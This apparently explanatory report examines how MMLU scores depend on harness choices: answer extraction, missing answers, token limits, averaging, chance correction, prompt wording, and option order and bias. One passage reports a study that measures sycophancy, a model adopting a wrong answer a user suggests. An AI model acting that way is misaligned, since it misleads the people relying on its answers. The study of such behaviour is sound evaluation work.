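In science and mathematics, where free writing helps most, even the patterns gave higher scores without the fixed form, despite more extraction failures. In the humanities, the prompt made little difference, except that solved examples helped somewhat. Longer responses also brought diminishing returns, and moving the answer from about 100 to about 1,000 characters into the response raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and a limit of 512 tokens, and none was a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands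 of tokens.

The trade-off largely disappears if the format applies only to the last line. *BERT-as-a-Judge* compared three instructions across its 36 models.

| Instruction | MMLU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only "Final answer: X" | 59.4 | 38.0 | 43.1 |
| End with "Final answer: X" | 62.0 | 44.3 | 73.6 |
| No instruction about format | 60.5 | 42.6 | 73.6 |

Telling models to give only the answer lowered scores by 30 points in arithmetic but by less than 3 on MMLU, where more of the questions depend on recall. Specifying the format of only the last line did at least as well as giving no instruction on all three tests. That makes it the best choice of prompt, but the extraction rule still has to handle answers like "B) Cranial".

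Extraction is rarely a problem when the prompt asks for the answer format that the extraction rule expects. In *ABCD*, most models used the expected phrase "answer is" in over 95% of their MMLU-Pro responses.

Extraction rules vary a lot. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) lists nine published extractors. OpenAI's simple-evals takes the first "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D, and otherwise returns nothing. On MMLU's STEM subjects, the Qwen2.5-Math code first looks for a letter after "answer is" or "choice is". If it finds none, it takes the last standalone letter from A to E, in upper or lower case, so the word "a" in a closing sentence could be read as answer A.

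### Should a badly formatted answer cost marks?

Some of these losses may be deserved, because a model that writes a sentence when the prompt asks for a letter hasn't followed the instruction. Software that passes the answer to another program needs it in the agreed form, and someone marking exam answer sheets wouldn't look for answers written elsewhere. Inspect Evals applies this standard by marking invalid output as wrong.

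The opposing view is that MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge. *BERT-as-a-Judge* accepts that following a format is an important ability but argues that it shouldn't distort scores for factual knowledge, mathematics or reading. Molfese and colleagues likewise warn that strict formats can hide models' abilities. Verma recommends using the same validated rule for every model unless the purpose is to measure format compliance. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026), which sorts the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other attributes, argues that a score describes performance on a particular mixture of subjects, skills, formats and languages rather than a single well-defined ability. On that view, format is always part of the result and should be reported with it.

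The deductions don't reliably measure how well a model follows instructions, which weakens the case for making them. EuroLLM 1.7B left out the required phrase in 94.1% of its MMLU responses and lost 27.4 points, while Qwen3-32B included it in 99.9% and lost 27.9. Qwen3-32B arguably broke the rules too if it added anything to the letter, but few people would call these equal failures to follow an instruction. A slightly more tolerant pattern would probably have fixed the problem for Qwen3-32B but not for EuroLLM 1.7B.

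The penalty also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly, because only a correct answer can lose a mark. If two models ignore the format on every question, one that would otherwise score 90% loses 90 points, while one that would otherwise score 25% loses only 25. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of how well a model follows format instructions. When the prompt doesn't specify a format, as in the question-only condition of Molfese and colleagues, an extraction failure is due entirely to the harness.

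Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting both accuracy, under a rule that people have checked against real responses, and the share of responses in the requested form. A developer who needs machine-readable output can then reject a model that often misses the requested form without misjudging its accuracy. Separating the two also matters for claims about training, because a model's score rises if it merely learns to end with the phrase a strict rule expects, just as it would if the model had learned more of the subject. *Same Answer, New Box* examines how much of reinforcement learning's improvement on tests outside the training domain comes from a change in answer format.

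## How are missing answers counted and subjects averaged?

Even a good extraction rule finds no answer in some responses. The model may have refused, argued for two options or run out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. The harness still has to score these responses, and then combine the scores from 57 subjects. The method used for either step can determine which model scores higher.

### Four ways to treat a missing answer

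Suppose a harness gives two models 1,000 questions each. Model X gives 900 readable answers, 800 of them right, and 100 responses in which the harness can't find a letter. All of model Y's answers are readable, and 820 are right. The harness can count X's missing answers as wrong, drop those questions from the total, assign a random letter, or ask the model again.

```
N = questions, R = right answers, M = missing answers

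count as wrong:   R / N
drop:             R / (N - M)
random letter:    (R + M/4) / N     on average
ask again:        (R + A) / N       A = right answers among the new ones
```

| Treatment | Model X (%) | Model Y (%) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 80.0 | 82.0 | Y |
| Drop | 88.9 | 82.0 | X |
| Random letter | 82.5 expected | 82.0 | X |
| Ask again | 80.0 to 90.0 | 82.0 | X, if more than 20 of the 100 new answers are right |

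Dropping the questions amounts to assuming that X would have done as well on them as on the rest. That usually makes X's score too high, because a model is more likely to ramble or run out of tokens on a hard question. The two models are also scored on slightly different sets of questions. In the extreme case, a model that answered one easy question correctly and refused all the others would score 100%.

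Filling in missing answers with random letters treats X as if it had guessed. A model with no readable answers then scores about 25% instead of zero, the same as a model with no knowledge of the material under letter scoring. But the result then depends partly on luck. The number of correct guesses among 100 has a standard deviation of about 4.3, so Y would still score higher in roughly one run in ten. Adding a quarter of a point for each missing answer gives the same average without the luck. If the test had ten options per question instead of four, X's expected score would be 81.0%, and Y would lead.

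However the evaluator counts missing answers, X's score must be between 80% (all of them wrong) and 90% (all of them right). Anyone who knows the number of missing answers can work out this range. If another model's score falls inside it, which model ranks higher depends on how the missing answers are counted.

### Who uses which treatment

Evaluations commonly count a missing answer as wrong. Inspect Evals does this, and so did Jo and colleagues when they compared extraction rules. It also happens by default when a harness compares the whole response with a letter, because a full sentence can't match. According to Jo and colleagues, HELM makes this comparison after converting the text to lowercase and removing spaces and punctuation.

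The way missing answers are counted has little effect on a score if few are missing. Yeom and colleagues counted a response to a translated MMLU question as wrong if it contained no extractable option. Such responses made up at most 4.2% of the total for any of their ten models, so counting them differently could have changed a model's score by no more than 4.2 percentage points.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU questions to measure sycophancy, here a model's tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user has suggested. It excludes responses without a letter from both accuracy and the sycophancy rate, but includes them when reporting how often extraction succeeded. Excluding them is easier to defend for sycophancy than for knowledge, since a missing answer doesn't show whether the model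 gave in to the user.

The policy probably affects their three models unequally. For Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's Nemotron-30B, Han and colleagues let the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, close the chain of thought themselves if necessary, add the marker that comes before the answer, and take the most probable letter. This form of asking again almost always produces an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses a different response format that doesn't allow this, so they search its text with ten patterns, which can fail to find an answer.

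MMLU-Pro's published fallback is a random option. With ten options, this is worth only about a tenth of a point per missing answer.

Refusals go through the same procedure, and how they are counted can greatly change a subject's score. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every Moral Scenarios question, gets zero in that subject if refusals count as wrong and about 25% if the harness assigns random letters. If the harness drops them, the subject's accuracy is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the evaluator has to leave the subject out of the macro-average or choose a value for it.

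### Responses that reach the length limit

A harness stops each response at a fixed number of tokens, and the right limit depends on how much the model has to write. For the chat versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* specifies 10 tokens when the prompt includes five solved examples and the model only has to write a letter, and 1,024 tokens when the model writes a chain of thought.

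Verma measured the effect of too low a limit by running Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K arithmetic problems repeatedly, changing only the limit between runs. Reasoning mode was off for the main series.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Responses cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

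With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of the responses finished and 51.55% were right, so at least one response in ten reached the right answer before the harness cut it off. The share of responses cut off is a warning sign, but it isn't the same as the share of missing answers.

A token limit that is adequate with reasoning off can be too short with reasoning on. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, every response stopped before the model had finished reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. When Yeom and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with the same limit, two-thirds of its responses ended in the middle of its reasoning, so they turned reasoning off and generated all of that model's responses again.

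Verma recommends raising the token limit on a small trial sample until almost no responses reach it and the score stops rising. This works when the model only needs more tokens to finish, but it may not work for the MMLU responses that Jo and colleagues found unfinished at 4,096 tokens, since repetition was the main cause. The table shows what happened to these responses under the best extraction rule for each model.

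| Model | Unfinished (% of all responses) | Right (% of unfinished) | Wrong (%) | No answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 37.1 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9 | 33.8 | 22.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 42.1 | 53.6 | 4.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.7 | 26.6 | 65.7 | 7.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

The best rules for Qwen3-8B and R1-Llama-8B look only for capital letters, so they nearly always found one. For R1-Llama-8B, only 29% of those letters were right, little better than choosing at random. The best rule for the other three models looks for phrases such as "the correct answer is". It found nothing in 31% to 55% of the unfinished responses, but the letters it did find were right 54% to 60% of the time. Differences between the models could explain part of this contrast.

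Dropping unfinished responses can also inflate a model's score. R1-Qwen3-8B scored 77.6% with every response included. Without the unfinished ones, it would have scored about 81.4%, and the gap between it and Qwen3-32B would have narrowed from 4.5 points to 2.0. Asking again is fairer in this respect, because every model still has to answer every question. Jo and colleagues found that a second call asking for the final letter raised accuracy on the unfinished responses, although the model then has to give an answer that its reasoning never reached.

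### Averaging over 57 subjects

Once every question has a mark, the harness combines the marks. In the first subject, c1 is the number of right answers and n1 is the number of questions, and so on up to c57 and n57.

```
micro-average = (c1 + c2 + ... + c57) / (n1 + n2 + ... + n57)
macro-average = (c1/n1 + c2/n2 + ... + c57/n57) / 57
```

The micro-average gives every question the same weight, while the macro-average gives every subject the same weight. Professional Law, with 1,534 questions, makes up 10.9% of the micro-average but only 1.75% of the macro-average, because it is one of 57 subjects. Abstract Algebra has only 100 questions, so each one counts as much in the macro-average as about 15 Professional Law questions.

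The choice also shifts weight between whole fields.

| Group | Share of micro-average (%) | Share of macro-average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 33.5 | 22.8 |
| Social sciences | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| STEM | 22.5 | 33.3 |
| Other | 22.1 | 22.8 |

The macro-average almost exactly swaps the weights of humanities and STEM, so a model that is strong in mathematics and science will tend to score higher under it.

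A single weak subject can change which of two models ranks higher, depending on how subjects are averaged. Suppose one model scores 60% in Professional Law and 80% in every other subject, while another scores 78.5% in all 57. The first model ranks below the second by micro-average, at 77.8%, but above it by macro-average, at 79.6%.

Neither set of weights has much of a rationale. Law counts about 15 times as much as algebra in the micro-average because the students who collected the test found 1,534 law questions, not because anyone judged law to be that much more important. The list of subjects, which determines the weights in the macro-average, is just as arbitrary. The test splits mathematics by level and topic, so it gets five shares (counting high school statistics), while all of philosophy outside ethics and logic gets one. The micro-average is the natural choice for measuring the share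 of MMLU questions a model can answer, and the macro-average for measuring its typical performance across subjects.

### Which average do developers report?

In the original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used the micro-average, which they called "average weighted accuracy". Their overall score for GPT-3, 43.9%, is consistent with this. Weighting GPT-3's four group scores by the number of questions gives 43.8%, and weighting them by the number of subjects gives 43.3%.

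lm-evaluation-harness also uses the micro-average for MMLU by default, according to *Groups & Benchmarks*, its documentation page on combined scores. Changing `weight_by_size` from true to false produces the macro-average.

Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, ran an early version of the same harness but did its own averaging. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, the user ykoreeda (2023) couldn't reproduce the leaderboard's MMLU score by averaging the subject scores. A maintainer replied that the score was the average of all the subject scores (a macro-average), and the public discussion ended without an explanation for the mismatch.

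The OLMES standard also specifies the macro-average. Meta reports the macro-average for Llama 3.1 and gives the micro-averages in its evaluation notes. The macro-averages below come from Meta's results table for the base models.

| Llama 3.1 base model | Micro-average (%) | Macro-average (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 65.6 | 66.7 | +1.1 |
| 70B | 79.0 | 79.3 | +0.3 |
| 405B | 85.4 | 85.2 | −0.2 |

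The macro-average is higher than the micro-average when a model tends to do worse in the larger subjects, as the smallest model evidently did. For the chat versions with five solved examples, the published macro-averages are 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3%, and the micro-averages are the same or up to 0.4 points higher. Differences this small won't mislead anyone about how good a model is, but they can reverse the order of two models that are half a point apart if one developer reports the micro-average and the other the macro-average.

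Evaluators who use only part of the test also change how subjects are weighted, sometimes without saying so. Yeom and colleagues drew 240 questions from each of the four subject groups, so each group makes up a quarter of their score. HELM Lite uses only five of the 57 subjects.

### Correction for chance

A simple correction for random guessing rescales scores so that 25%, the score expected from guessing, becomes zero and 100% stays the same.

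```
corrected score = (accuracy - 0.25) / 0.75
```

The formula assumes that a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives the corrected score. An accuracy of 62.5% becomes 50%, and 80% becomes 73.3%. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, because they can often rule out one or two options and may favour certain letters, so the corrected score rescales accuracy but doesn't measure a model's knowledge.

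On MMLU alone, the correction for chance makes every gap between models a third wider but can't change their order. It can change the order in an average of several tests with different chance levels, which is why Hugging Face adopted it for its second leaderboard. That leaderboard used MMLU-Pro instead of MMLU, so the correction subtracted 0.10 and divided by 0.90. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer explained to Ilyasch2 that the general method is to subtract the chance score, then divide by the difference between the maximum score and the chance score.

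Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* illustrates the effect of correcting for chance with two models and two tests. On a test with written answers, where guessing scores nothing, model A gets 0 and model B gets 10. On a test with two options per question, A gets 52 and B gets 40. A has the higher plain average, 26 against 25, but Hugging Face ranks B first after the correction because both models are close to chance on the second test.

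B's 40 is below the chance score of 50, so the formula turns it into −20. The corrected averages are then 2 for A and −5 for B, and A still leads. B leads, with 5 against 2, only if the leaderboard also raises negative scores to zero, a step the example doesn't spell out. This is reasonable when a low score is bad luck, but it would also hide a model that scores below chance because the harness can't extract its answers.

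The correction for MMLU-Pro also wrongly assumed that every question has ten options. A leaderboard user, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% have only three to nine, so the real chance score must be between 10.2% and 14.0%. The maintainers agreed and said they had assumed ten throughout for consistency. ekurtic proposed correcting each group of questions by its own number of options, but the discussion closed for inactivity without a fix. The error is tiny for a strong model, but it could account for most of the corrected score of a model close to chance.

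### Penalties for guessing

Ordinary MMLU scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model never loses marks by guessing. Some exams for people have discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. With four options, the usual deduction is a third of a point. A random guess then gains one point a quarter of the time and loses a third of a point otherwise, averaging zero.

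This deduction gives the same result as the correction for chance when a model answers every question, but the two differ when answers are missing. Model X from the start of this section has 800 right answers, 100 wrong and 100 missing, so it gets 800 − 100/3 points, or 76.7%. Model Y has 820 right and 180 wrong, so it gets 76.0%. X leads, as it does with random letters, because the deduction and the random-letter method always rank models the same way on average.

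The effect is larger when models differ in how often they guess. Suppose model G correctly answers 680 of 1,000 questions without guessing and guesses on the other 320, getting 80 right. Model H correctly answers 700 without guessing and gives no answer to the other 300.

| Marking scheme | Model G (%) | Model H (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | 76.0 | 70.0 |
| Minus a third of a point per wrong answer | 68.0 | 70.0 |
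| Minus one point per wrong answer | 52.0 | 70.0 |
| A quarter of a point per abstention, no deduction | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Unanswered questions dropped | 76.0 | 100.0 |

H can answer more questions without guessing but trails by six points under ordinary scoring. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer removes the benefit of guessing and shows H's actual two-point lead. Giving a quarter of a point for each abstention also puts H ahead, but compresses the scale. Deducting a full point for each wrong answer penalizes guessing heavily, which suits uses where wrong answers do real harm. Dropping the unanswered questions is the worst of the five schemes, because H could score 100% however few questions it could answer.

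More generally, suppose a wrong answer costs p points, an abstention earns a points, and a model thinks its best answer has probability q of being right. It gains by answering only if

```
q > (a + p) / (1 + p)
```

If a wrong answer loses a third of a point and an abstention scores zero, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right. The threshold rises to 50% if a wrong answer loses a full point.

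A model can use such a threshold only if its confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 was poorly calibrated, and its average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Under a penalty for wrong answers, a model like that would often make the wrong choice about whether to answer or abstain, so its score would reflect calibration as well as subject knowledge. An evaluator may want that, but the score would measure something different from an ordinary MMLU score.

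Evaluators can't simply apply a penalty for wrong answers to existing MMLU results either. The usual prompts tell the model to choose an option, and letter scoring allows nothing else. If models answer every question, the penalty doesn't change their ranking. A proper test would need a prompt that states the marking scheme and offers an explicit way to abstain. The harness would also have to distinguish deliberate abstentions from responses it failed to read. Otherwise, an unreadable wrong answer would score higher than a readable one.

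## How do the prompt, the examples and the order of options change the score?

Changing the solved examples, the order of the four options or a word in the prompt can change a model's score. None of these changes alters the meaning of a question, so a model that can answer it correctly should do so every time.

### Wording and punctuation

*When Benchmarks are Targets* measured the effect of many such changes on 11 open models from 2023, using letter scoring. Small wording changes had almost no effect. Removing the subject's name from the first line, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", changed no model's score by more than 1.4 points. With five solved examples in the prompt, every score changed by less than half a point, and the "Correct Answer:" version did not alter the ranking of the 11 models.

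Punctuation can change the score far more. The original MMLU prompt puts a blank line between solved examples. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator while keeping the examples the same. It put the examples and the question in a single user message to a chat model.

| Chat model | Best score (%) | Worst score (%) | Average over separators (%) |
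|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (!) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (@) | 33.0 (?) | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (!) | 41.5 (#) | 49.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (!) | 30.8 (?) | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (new line) | 33.7 (&) | 39.8 |

The choice of separator could put any model in the comparison first. But this set-up was already fragile. Llama 3.1 8B's best score of 52.0% is far below the 68.7% that vLLM's developers list for it when the examples are given as separate turns of a conversation. GPT-4o's 33.0% with a question mark as the separator probably reflects replies in an unexpected form, since changing the separator doesn't change what the model knows. Telling the model in the first line which separator to expect raised average accuracy by 14.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B and by about 3 points for the two Llama models.

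Rewriting the whole instruction has an effect somewhere between these extremes. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) ran nine open chat models on MMLU-Pro with ten prompts. They set aside one prompt that sharply lowered every model's score, perhaps because it demanded only a single letter but also a closing sentence. Across the other nine prompts, accuracy varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points, depending on the model. Some of these prompts asked for a chain of thought and others didn't, so the range reflects more than wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a larger experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the prompt also changed the models' ranking.

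### The number and order of examples

In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, all 11 models scored higher with five solved examples than with none. Base models gained 2.1 to 4.1 points and chat models 0.4 to 2.1. Some of the gain comes from the examples being on the same subject as the question. Mistral 7B scored 62.4% with the usual examples but 59.6% with five from an unrelated subject, the same as with none. Llama 2 7B kept about half of its gain with unrelated examples. Examples also make models less sensitive to other changes in the prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity on MMLU fell substantially with the first example.

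The letters of the examples' answers usually have little effect on the score. *When Benchmarks are Targets* reports losses of 12 to 28 points for four models when all five examples had the same correct letter. However, it compares scores on three subjects with scores on the whole test, which is easier. Most of the losses disappear when the results are compared with the same models' ordinary scores on those three subjects. Across all 11 models and four letters, only three of the 44 results differ from the ordinary scores by more than five points. The largest difference is Llama 2 7B's fall from 33.3% to 22.0% when every example's answer was A.

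Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, with the same 1,000 MMLU questions each time.

| Order of the examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (as in the source) | 35.8 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 0 | 48.0 |
| 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 | 51.0 |
| 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 68.9 |
| 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 | 69.8 |

With 1,000 questions, chance might account for a difference of three or four points but not 34, so the result shows that order can greatly change this model's score with this prompt. As Verma acknowledges, it doesn't show how large the effect typically is. Five examples have 120 possible orders, and the range across five of those orders is a poor guide to the average change between two. A different set of examples or another model might show hardly any effect. Both high scores came from orders that start with example 4, which may be the cause or a coincidence. Even the best score is well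 below the 82% or so that Jo and colleagues got from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, so the prompt may have suited the model badly in every order.

Most evaluators use the examples in their published order, so example order seldom explains why two groups report different scores for the same model. The published order can still favour one model over another.

### Selection bias

Many models favor certain answers regardless of their content. This is called selection bias, and it can favor a letter, such as A, or a position, such as the first option. It has the most influence when the model gives several options similar probabilities, because a small bias can then decide the answer.

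The most direct way to measure a model's bias toward certain answer positions is to put the correct answer in the same position in every question and run the test once for each position. An unbiased model would get about the same score all four times. These are some of the results from *When Benchmarks are Targets*, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original order (%) | All correct at A (%) | At B (%) | At C (%) | At D (%) |
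|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 34B | 73.4 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 61.1 | 41.8 | 62.2 | 75.1 | 57.7 |
| phi-2 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4 | 30.8 | 69.4 | 50.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8 | 66.4 | 30.4 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

Llama 2 7B is strongly biased toward option A, while its chat version is biased toward B. Moving every correct answer to B raises Llama 2 7B Chat from tenth place to second. Shifts like this are behind the paper's main finding that small changes move models by up to eight places. Moving every correct answer to A raises Llama 2 7B even further, from last place to first.

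Putting every correct answer under the same letter is an extreme condition. The real answer key is nearly balanced overall, so a model's preference for one letter gains it points on some questions and loses it points on others. The four results for Llama 2 7B average 39.1%, not far from its ordinary 41.8%.

The recall standard deviation (RStd) needs only one run. It measures how much a model's recall varies across the four answer letters, where recall for a letter is the share of questions with that correct letter that the model answers correctly.

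```
recall(L) = right answers among questions whose key is L / questions whose key is L
RStd      = standard deviation of recall(A), recall(B), recall(C), recall(D)
```

The weakness of this version is that the questions with answer D may be harder than those with answer A. In a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found 41 whose correct answer refers to other options, as "all of the above" does, and 37 of those answers are at D. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate each option separately, so that position couldn't influence it. It still did worse on questions with answer D, but its accuracy on them rose from 77.4% to 82.6% when the questions whose answers refer to other options were left out. To avoid the problem, Hanna and Feng rotate the options so that every question has its correct answer at each position once, and calculate RStd from all the rotations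 together.

### Shuffling the options

A random shuffle is closer to what might happen in practice. *When Benchmarks are Targets* shuffled the option texts in three subjects, after checking by hand that no option referred to another. Yi 6B fell from third place to ninth, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth. But the three subjects together have only 300 questions, and the models in seventh to ninth place after the shuffle were five questions apart. The paper also tested moving each option together with its letter across the whole test, so a list might run C, A, D, B. All 11 models lost between 1.3 and 9.7 points, but none moved more than two places.

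Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, looked at individual questions instead. They made two shuffled versions of MMLU by moving the answer texts while keeping the letters in order, and tested ten models with five solved examples in the prompt. Their metric counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, and averages the result over the two shuffled versions.

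```
metric = average over shuffles of (questions right in both the original and the shuffle / all questions)
```

This number can't exceed the ordinary score, and it is lower when some of the model's correct answers were lucky guesses. The correction for chance assumes that a model knows some answers and picks at random on the rest. Under the same assumption, a model that guessed correctly will be right again after a shuffle one time in four, so a model with accuracy a should get (5a − 1)/4. The last column applies this formula.

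| Model | MMLU (%) | Right in both (%) | Drop (points) | Expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 5.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9 | 72.4 | 6.5 | 73.6 |
| Yi 34B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 8.1 | 69.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.6 | 60.7 | 9.9 | 63.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.4 | 60.9 | 9.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 10.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 58.0 |
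| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.3 | 46.5 | 12.8 | 49.1 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 14.9 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 39.6 |

Guessing accounts for most of every drop, and for all of Llama 3 8B Instruct's. No model scores more than 3.6 points below the estimate. Gupta and colleagues take the drops as a sign that MMLU scores aren't robust, and note that weaker models and problem-solving subjects suffer most. Guessing would produce the same pattern, since models guess more where their accuracy is low. The last few points may come from selection bias, or from breaking up lists of numbers that ran in order, as the options in over 95% of MMLU questions originally do. Only the two Mixtral models, 0.2 points apart, change places in the ranking.

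### Other symbols for the options

Replacing the option labels A, B, C and D with other symbols has a larger effect on the whole test. *When Benchmarks are Targets* tested common symbols ($, &, # and @) and then rare characters (œ, §, a Cyrillic letter and ü). Every model scored lower with both sets. Llama 2 70B lost 2.8 points with the rare characters, while phi-2 lost 24.6 and fell from sixth place to tenth. Yi 6B fell from third to seventh.

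The team suggests that a model this sensitive may have overfitted to the style of the benchmark, but couldn't check because the training data isn't public. A simpler possibility is that many real exams label options with letters in alphabetical order, and a model may just be bad at using labels it has never seen in that role. Familiar labels seem to lower the score less. In *Mind the Gap*, numbering the options lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by less than two points.

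The team also used new symbols to try to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. They shuffled the symbols while keeping the option texts in place, then shuffled the texts while keeping the symbols in place. The bias changed unpredictably both times, and they couldn't work out how much each preference contributes to it.

### Are stronger models steadier?

Hanna and Feng tested four models on their 1,140 MMLU questions, with the answer options in all four rotations. Their flip rate is the share of questions on which a model doesn't choose the same answer text in all four rotations. The last column again assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It would then choose the same text all four times by chance on one in 64 of the questions it guesses.

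| Model | Accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | Flip rate expected from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 53.7 |

More accurate models are also steadier, by roughly as much as their accuracy implies, but the two don't always improve together. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason first raised its accuracy by 6.5 points and cut its RStd from 5.6 to 0.8, but hardly changed its flip rate. The model stopped favouring particular positions, but its answers to individual questions didn't become more consistent.

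The steadiest results come from reasoning models on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions. GPT-5 answered 0.5% of the questions correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other, compared with 6.2% for the least steady of the six larger models. Using three very different prompts also made no meaningful difference to GPT-5's results. Two small models switched between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of questions when the options were shuffled, but much of that was random variation. When Ku asked them each question five times without changing anything, they gave the same answer all five times on fewer than half of the questions.

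A model that scores 98.8% on the LSAT has little room to change, so the LSAT is a weak test of whether scores are stable. Reasoning models' scores do change on harder questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) changed the order of options and the position of the correct answer in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scores mostly shifted by more than 5 points. The set has only 198 questions, so 5 points is about ten questions.

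A model's size predicts its sensitivity to the prompt less reliably than its accuracy does. On MMLU, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that larger models in a family were less sensitive. But when Su and colleagues changed the separator, Llama 3.1 70B's score changed almost as much as the 8B version's. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models on questions about images. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model's score varied less with the prompt format than the smaller one's (2.6 points against 7.1), while the larger Gemma 3 model's score varied more (5.9 against 3.9). The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models also varied substantially.

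### Remedies and their cost

Averaging over several versions of the prompt is the simplest remedy. If the versions put the correct answer at each position equally often, a preference for one letter or position no longer helps or hurts overall. Nalbandyan and colleagues also report the lowest and highest scores, which show how misleading a single score can be. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B leads the 70B version by 75% to 63% with one order of options but by only 70.5% to 69.5% with another. The same paper also reports a consistency rate, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. This rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong. In repeated runs with random sampling, the small Qwen2 7B had the highest consistency on MMLU-Pro, 92.5%, despite its low accuracy.

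A stricter measure is worst-case accuracy, which *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) defines as the share of questions a model gets right in every order of the options. Four options have 24 possible orders, so the paper tests only four, with each option appearing once in each position. The result is an upper bound on accuracy across all 24, because testing more orders could lower the score but never raise it. Four orders are enough to exclude most lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random gets all four right on one question in 256, and a model that always answers A never does. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, compared several metrics and found that one they call worst accuracy was most closely linked to how often answers change with the prompt.

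In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) combine accuracy and consistency into one score, Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy (CoRA). They use 20 versions of each four-option question. Some shuffle the options, some replace a wrong option with "none of the above", and some offer only the correct answer and one wrong one.

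```
always right      = share of questions right in every version
consistency index = 1 - (accuracy - always right)
CoRA              = accuracy × consistency index
```

| Model | Accuracy | Always right | Consistency index | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

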